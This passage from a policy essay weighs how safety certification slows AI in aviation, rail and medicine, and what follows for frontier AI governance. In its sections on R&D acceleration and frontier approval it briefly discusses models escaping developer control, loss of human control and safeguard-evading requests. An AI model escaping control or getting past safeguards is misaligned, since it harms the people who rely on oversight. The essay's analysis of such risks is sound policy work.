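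Narayanan and Kapoor's list is better evidence that adoption lags than of why it lags. Courts may use an old technique to predict reoffending because it does about as well as a neural network when the only data are a person's age and a few past convictions, or because they lack the staff to run anything more complicated. Another example on the list, Epic's sepsis model, spread to hundreds of hospitals on weak evidence, so poor assurance did not slow adoption there. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that more empirical work would help establish how long the lags are and what causes them.

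Much of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly doesn't depend on safety or on whether neural networks can be assured. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

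*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also argues that slow use leads to slow improvement. It says that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation" because AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Its example is driverless cars. Better software lets the cars drive in harder conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

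### What critics accept and what they dispute

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work and large institutions, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reflects institutions and reveals little about AI itself, which could still change human life more than any earlier technology.

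Newman's *Lab vs. Life* examines the assumption that each round of progress has to wait until people have widely used the results of the last one. People who expect faster change could object that developers can improve some abilities, especially coding, in a laboratory, and that a model with very strong coding skills may then learn other work quickly. They could also argue that early adopters, such as start-ups or countries with little regulation, might out-compete cautious rivals.

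Early adopters put less competitive pressure on cautious firms in the sectors with the strictest assurance requirements. A German regional railway does not lose passengers to a less careful railway abroad, and airlines that compete on a route mostly fly aircraft certified to similar standards. In software or marketing, however, a cautious firm can lose customers within months to one that adopts AI sooner.

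### How much people and firms use AI

A general slowdown should be visible in the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. They estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the survey misses firms that build AI into their own software. It also argues that search engines and smartphones, which became widespread within years, are a better comparison than the personal computer.

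According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Figures like this count even people who try a chatbot once a month. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using its more capable "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first ones came out.

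Revenue is a better measure of how heavily people use AI, because heavy users generally pay more. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or 15-fold over the two years. In the first months of 2026, it grew at a rate of 8-fold a year. Revenue might have grown even faster if these companies' models could be used to fly aircraft, but the figures show no general slowdown.

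Regulated organisations also use AI heavily when they can choose tasks that don't need approval. American hospitals did this with generative note-taking tools, as the previous section described. Missing assurance seems to have influenced what hospitals used AI for much more than whether they used it.

Software engineering has changed fastest. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real software projects was hard to measure but appeared modest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic is not a typical firm, since it uses its own AI,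 but programmers elsewhere have the same advantage over aircraft makers because they can run code, test it and undo it if it fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. Civil certification doesn't apply to military AI, so an armed force can buy a learned system that no civil regulator would approve. Daedalean's move to defence suggests that some developers will turn to military customers to avoid civil certification, but it is hard to tell how many have. Armed forces also run their own safety tests but publish few of the results.

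### Seven years of aviation standards and of language models

Aviation's committee on machine learning began work the same year OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how quickly models then improved at mathematics, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) covers the latest results.

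| Year | Aviation's standards committee | General AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Starts work | GPT-2 writes short passages of text |
| 2021 | Publishes its Statement of Concerns | GPT-3, from 2020, can do software tasks that take a person about 9 seconds |
| 2023 | Reaches draft 5B | Models can't reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2025 | Receives about 1,800 comments on a draft | A model wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
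| 2026 | Still has only a draft, which stops at level C | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours and helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years |

General models evidently could improve before aviation adopted neural networks in critical functions. The comparison can't show whether they would have improved faster if regulators had accepted such uses from the start, but a certified runway detector seems unlikely to have made general models better at tasks such as proving theorems.

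Measures of what AI can do often allow failure rates that no safety assessor would accept, so the comparison also doesn't mean that certification should have become easy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person more than 14 hours, but only half the time. For tasks it could complete 80% of the time, the estimate fell to about an hour. Even an 80% success rate is far too low for level C.

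### Would more revenue have made models more capable?

Companies that can't sell AI for certified functions earn less, and might therefore spend less on the computing power that makes models better. How much this matters depends on how fast their other revenue is growing. Suppose certified uses would have provided a share *s* of a company's revenue, and that revenue multiplies by *g* each year. Without those uses, the company reaches any given level of revenue later, by

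*t* = −ln(1 − *s*) / ln *g* years

If certified uses would have brought in 10% of revenue, a company growing 4.7-fold a year is set back about 25 days without them. If they would have brought in half, it is set back a little over five months. A company growing 20% a year, a rate more typical of an ordinary successful business, would be set back seven months even in the 10% case.

The leading AI companies also raise money from investors long before they earn it from customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left, but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If growth slows before those payments are due, the markets closed to AI will matter more than they do now.

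A specialist company that makes only runway cameras or obstacle detectors for trains may get nearly all its revenue from certified products, and may run out of money while it waits for approval. Missing assurance can therefore hold back the technology for a particular job while having almost no effect on general models.

### Would more operating data?

For some AI abilities, the data lost when adoption is delayed matters more than the lost revenue. EASA keeps neural networks out of levels A and B partly because aviation has little operating experience with them, but the exclusion means aviation can gain very little of that experience. A shortage of test data also held back the German rail project.

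Developers can get around part of this by running a network without giving it control. They could mount a runway camera on ordinary flights and compare the network's estimates with the aircraft's recorded position. This would produce plenty of images and reveal many errors, but it would not show what happens when the network steers, because each mistake would then change the images that follow.

Models learning to write code or prove theorems don't need data from aircraft, trains or hospitals. A computer can run their programs or check their proofs, so they can make millions of attempts without hurting anyone. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is harder to collect because nobody has written it down, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. But advertising agencies face this obstacle as much as railways do, and better safety evidence would not remove it.

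### Research inside AI companies

AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones. This work doesn't depend on revenue or data from uses that require certification. A developer doesn't need approval from an aviation or medical regulator to let its model write training code, and it doesn't need to find a buyer because it uses the model itself. Each experiment produces new data, often within hours, and a failed one mostly wastes computing time.

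Patel reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. METR then spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

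These estimates are rough. The acceleration could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. Still, even the low estimates show acceleration, at a time when aviation and rail accepted almost no learned systems in critical functions.

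Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Part of a model's improvement comes from more computing power for training, and the rest comes from better methods. If the computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. None of these inputs depends directly on a certified product, but computing power costs money, so a large enough loss of revenue would eventually slow progress too.

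People disagree about how far AI self-improvement can go. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 to Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who considers self-improvement central to the disagreement. They thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. They also argued that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI mostly lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them, though they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. Their argument still holds for aircraft, since a more capable model does not by itself shorten a certification programme,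 but it is weaker for AI research, where a company can use its improved model the same day.

### Could AI produce the missing evidence?

More capable AI might make certification easier by doing some of the assurance work. This is most promising where engineers have already written down exactly what a system must do. A model can draft a proof that a program meets its specification, and a much simpler program can then check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. Narayanan and Kapoor note that engineers already use formal verification on code written by AI.

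A model can also write conventional software for a function, so that the product contains no learned component. Engineers can trace that code to requirements and test it as they would code written by a person. This approach might have helped to compress the collision-avoidance tables, but it doesn't help with detecting a person on the track, because nobody knows how to write the rule for that.

AI could also review code. Anthropic checked past failures of its chatbot service and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Catching a third of such bugs is valuable for a website but far from enough for a function at level A. A second copy of the same model would probably help little, because it would miss many of the same bugs.

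AI could help test perception systems that use machine learning by suggesting hazards that engineers had overlooked, labelling images and creating unusual test scenes. For example, a railway might discover that it had not considered people lying down. But finding more kinds of failure does not reduce the number of independent trials needed to show that failures are rare. AI could simulate those trials with little effort, but engineers would still have to check the simulator against the real world.

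Authorities would also have to decide how far to trust evidence produced by AI, and evaluators already struggle to keep up with the models themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If a model produces the evidence for a runway detector and no simple program can check its reasoning, the regulator has to assess two learned systems, the model and the detector.

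## What follows for AI safety strategy?

Safety requirements have kept learned systems out of some critical functions, while general models have improved with few restrictions. Some people would keep these requirements, some would make them easier to meet, and some would extend them to frontier models, the most capable general models. Others would relax them because delay leads to deaths. The best choice depends largely on how much harm a failure could do and whether anyone could learn from it in time.

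### Keep the requirements

Strict requirements give developers an incentive to build systems that other people can check. Joby surrounded its learned functions with conventional monitors, and UpDoc left the insulin dose to a fixed algorithm. Both companies might have done the same under looser rules, but they would have had less reason to.

The other argument is that requirements give safety researchers more time. Pilots' unions and road safety campaigners defend strict rules in their own sectors, while the general case for delay comes from people who worry about losing control of advanced AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year might lower the total risk if researchers use it to work on safety. It also argues that delay eventually stops helping, because each further year of safety research probably achieves less than the one before, and somebody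 may create another dangerous technology in the meantime.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues to build up. A pause therefore lowers total risk only if people learn enough during it to make later models safer.

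If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−*H*)

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI research speeds itself up until a model surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control, so *H* is about 1.39. As the paper describes it, the process takes 18 months, and a lab puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety.

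Suppose that half of the hazard is state hazard, spread evenly over the 18 months. A six-month pause at the start then adds 0.23 to *H*. To make up for this, safety research during the pause has to cut the later hazard by at least a sixth. If it cuts it by half, the probability of catastrophe falls to 60%. If it achieves nothing, the probability rises to 80%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones. If he is right, the case for a pause is stronger.

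However, the rules for aircraft, trains and medical devices hold back narrow, supervised uses such as a runway camera and barely affect the training of general models, so they do not produce such a pause. At the growth rates of 2025, losing a tenth of its revenue would set a leading AI company back by less than a month, which would give safety researchers very little extra time. Strict rules therefore have to be justified by the safety of the aircraft, trains and devices they cover.

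Strict requirements can also push a technology towards uses that nobody checks. Some device makers reportedly turned to administrative tools that need no FDA approval, and Daedalean's technology went to a missile maker. Regulators who tighten a requirement should therefore look for the nearest substitute it doesn't cover and arrange some check on that too. The check can be simple, like the test on old records that exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model.

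### Make safety easier to prove

If developers have no way to show that a system is safe, researchers could try to develop one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of approaches that aim for mathematical guarantees. These approaches need a model of the part of the world the AI system affects, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that the system meets the specification within that model. ARIA's *Funded projects* calls the last part a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can check efficiently.

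Take a learned controller that steers an aircraft along a runway in gusty wind. One kind of certificate gives every possible state *s* of the aircraft a number *V*(*s*) that meets three conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at least 1 wherever the aircraft has left the runway.
- From any state on the runway, the average value of *V* a moment later is no higher than its value now.

The probability that the aircraft ever leaves the runway is then at most *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. If a larger share of runs ended off the runway, the average value of *V* would have to rise. If *V*(*s*₀) were one in a billion, engineers could limit the risk to that level without flying billions of test hours. Finding a suitable *V* is hard, but AI can search for one, and a small, trusted program can check the result.

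The guarantee covers only the modelled aircraft, wind and runway. If the real runway is icier than the model allows, the proof is still correct but the aircraft may slide off. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection to proofs about ordinary software. The method also needs a specification, so it can't directly solve detecting a person on a railway track.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act only under mathematical guarantees. Teams would try it on problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials. ARIA hoped success would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only in this way.

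The agency has since dropped much of that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

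ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, due to end in 2027, now has two parts. One builds open-source tools for AI-assisted proof, and the other applies them, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. The approach has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

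The change makes success more likely, because engineers can often write down exactly what secure software must do, but it offers less direct help for learned systems in aircraft and trains. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to transport and medical devices, using a main controller, a monitor and a backup, which engineers would certify as one system, much like aviation's runtime monitors.

Britain is also trying to build an industry of independent assurance companies. In September 2025, the science and technology ministry (DSIT) published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which sets out plans to improve the quality of these companies and expand their market. According to UKAS, the national accreditation body, the plans include a fund for new assurance methods and better professional skills. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors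 and insurers have begun asking for assurance evidence, so there is some demand for assurance even where no regulator requires it.

These services may not provide the evidence that critical uses lack. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such a certificate is evidence about a company's processes, and provides little evidence about whether a particular detector finds people on a track.

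Better assurance also speeds up deployment, which is an explicit aim of the British policy. UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) records a minister's hope of making Britain "the most attractive home for businesses seeking to adopt AI". Whether faster deployment is a benefit depends partly on what the AI replaces. If assurance halves the risk of each use but use triples, the total harm from the system rises by half. Wider use can still be worthwhile if the system replaces something more dangerous, as Waymo's taxis appear to do on city streets, but not if it replaces something safer or if a certificate for one task leads people to rely on the system for others.

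One approach to such choices is differential technological development, which means trying to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues) gives the example of low-emission technologies, which governments have favoured to reduce climate risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the idea to AI by modelling how companies could move computing power from capability research to safety research.

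By this test, a tool for proving that a water system's firewall is secure looks good, because it reduces the damage that more capable AI could do. A general tool for training models to write proofs is harder to judge. ARIA plans to release its toolkit openly, and Dalrymple expects frontier companies to use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. He thinks both would benefit, since better models would make the tools more useful. But this training would also advance general capabilities, though probably only slightly, because general models can already prove very hard theorems.

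Assurance is more concerning where it would replace human oversight. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says success would allow AI to work safely in fields that now require a person in the loop. That could be a gain in an energy network if the model of the network is well tested and there is a reliable backup. But nobody has a model of the open world complete enough to justify removing human oversight of a general agent acting in it.

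### Require approval for frontier models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for requiring government approval, drawing on the FDA's example, but identifies seven preparatory steps.

Neither the United States nor Britain has such a requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a federal framework that companies can choose to join. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) explains that laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Stronger federal proposals exist. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that would also override state AI laws. Another bill would require a permit from a new federal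 department to work on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

The evidence for approval would probably take the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) re-examines how developers construct safety cases for frontier models, and cites a template for an "inability" argument about cyberattacks. Such an argument might go like this:

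1. The developer identifies a harm, such as a model helping a novice break into a power company.
2. Experts work out which abilities the model would need and design tests for them.
3. Testers try hard to get the model to succeed, including by giving it tools and extra training.
4. If it still fails, the developer argues that it cannot cause the harm.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability fails once the model acquires that ability. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Developers of such models have to argue instead that safeguards will prevent misuse. That claim is harder to test because the 3/*r* rule assumes that test cases resemble ordinary use, while an attacker searches for the request that gets past the safeguards.

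Several practices from aviation and medicine would still carry over. Developers could bear the burden of proof, set their targets before testing, and keep the test data away from the people who train the model. Independent assessors could examine the exact version the company intends to use, and a change control plan could specify which updates need a new review. But approval in those sectors also depends on conditions that frontier models don't meet.

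Aviation and medical regulators approve a product for a stated use. A general model has too many uses for testers to cover, from writing code to discussing a patient's symptoms. Authorities could approve each use separately, as they do now. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to start with existing laws for each sector. Regulating by sector makes sense for a diagnostic app, but no sector regulator is responsible for a model that could escape its developer's control.

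Assessors of frontier models also have no reference system. Earlier assessors could compare IDx-DR with expert graders, and a collision-avoidance network with the table it imitated, but no earlier system shows what chance of losing control of an AI would be acceptable. Comparing each model with its predecessor would repeat a weakness of the FDA's 510(k) route, where small losses can add up from one device to the next.

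There is also no useful operating record for rare catastrophes. Suppose a government wants 95% confidence that a new model has less than a 1% chance of causing one. If it relied on the record alone, it would need about 300 comparable models that had each finished their period of use without causing a catastrophe. Even that record would be weak evidence about a more capable model.

Regulators should rely on the power to withdraw permission only where failures are frequent, visible and limited, and where withdrawal stops the system. California could let robotaxis start operating on weak evidence of safety because ordinary crashes would expose an unsafe fleet within weeks, and each crash would harm only a few people. Misleading answers from a customer service chatbot could also meet these conditions, but a loss of control over an AI system does not. Withdrawal also comes too late for a model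 that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

A frontier model can cause harm before it is released, whereas an aircraft design is dangerous only once someone builds and flies the aircraft. AI developers run new models on their own computers and increasingly use them to build the next ones. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Requiring approval only at release would miss such incidents and could encourage companies to keep their strongest models for internal use.

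Some proposals therefore address earlier stages. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose AI's role in developing new models. Another proposal would require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, finds this practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had met them.

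The main difficulty with approval is that, without an accepted assurance method, the authority must either refuse everything or accept weak evidence. Aviation regulators can refuse neural networks at levels A and B with little loss because conventional software already does those jobs. Refusing frontier models would amount to a moratorium above the threshold. People who think the next models could be catastrophic may want that, while people who consider the danger remote will think it sacrifices a lot for little benefit.

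National governments also worry about acting alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing because it could restrict access to models developed abroad. Britain is instead giving another £120 million to its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release.

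GovAI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while acting too late may leave society exposed. California's law is meant to produce better evidence first. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims. This resembles the FAA's approach of learning from individual projects before writing general standards. The approach seems reasonable for harms that people can correct, but it offers little protection if the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe.

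### Lower the bar

The best-known argument for accepting imperfect systems comes from RAND. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra, who also co-wrote *Driving to Safety*, and David Groves published RAND's *The Enemy of Good*. They compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of their scenarios:

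| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, self-driving cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people drive, and how safe ordinary cars become. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios, and over the short term in most.

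A simplified version of the calculation shows where the benefit comes from. If *D* is the number of deaths expected without driverless cars, *s* is their share of all miles and *e* is their safety advantage, then

lives saved each year = *D* × *s* × *e*

With 40,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of the miles would save 400 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save 28,800. Most of the benefit of starting early comes from reaching the later stage sooner. RAND argues that an early start helps because cars improve faster as they gather experience on the road, and because buyers need time to replace their old cars.

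By the same calculation, early failures matter because a backlash that delays the later stage by one year would forgo as many saved lives as 72 years at the initial rate would provide. Kalra acknowledged that a single crash could provoke such a backlash, and thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes. Since then, Cruise's robotaxi business has closed after its 2023 crash, but Waymo has continued to expand.

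The argument also assumes that we can tell when a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Groves recognised that no accepted method existed for doing so. RAND's earlier figures imply that detecting a 10% difference in death rates would take roughly 45 billion miles, about four times as many as for a 20% difference. The practical lesson is to choose a threshold that is feasible to test and that an unsafe system would probably fail. California's minimum of 50,000 test miles is easy to reach, but a car five times as dangerous as a human driver could often pass. The accuracy targets for IDx-DR were better in both respects, because a single trial could test them.

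A lower average death rate may not be enough either. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children hit in school crossings by cars running red lights. Few people would accept this, although it would save 30,000 lives a year. Koopman would require cars to meet several conditions, including a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human-driven cars, no extra risk for groups such as pedestrians, and respect for traffic laws. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a car could meet the first condition and fail another. Koopman also warns that cheaper travel could lead to more driving. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel 12% further, deaths rise slightly.

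The case for rapid deployment also depends on what else could prevent the harm. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) object that promises of lives saved by driverless cars have crowded out discussion of other ways to make roads safer. If lower speed limits could save the same lives sooner, delaying driverless cars would do less harm than RAND's figures suggest.

Clinical trials offer a possible compromise. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a treatment so effective that researchers end the trial early and give it to everyone, and an author who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. A count of deaths doesn't settle the matter, because trials compare treated patients with untreated ones. Trials can also set rules in advance for stopping early, for benefit or for harm, and have independent experts apply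 them. Robotaxi companies and regulators could agree on similar rules before each expansion.

The harm from delay varies widely between uses. Delaying AI screening for diabetic eye disease does a lot of harm, because many patients would otherwise go unscreened. Delaying a neural network that lands airliners does little, because pilots and conventional autopilots already land them very safely. Delaying a frontier model could postpone new medicines as well as dangers. But RAND's argument for starting early depends on people surviving the first failures and learning from them, which would be impossible after a permanent loss of control.
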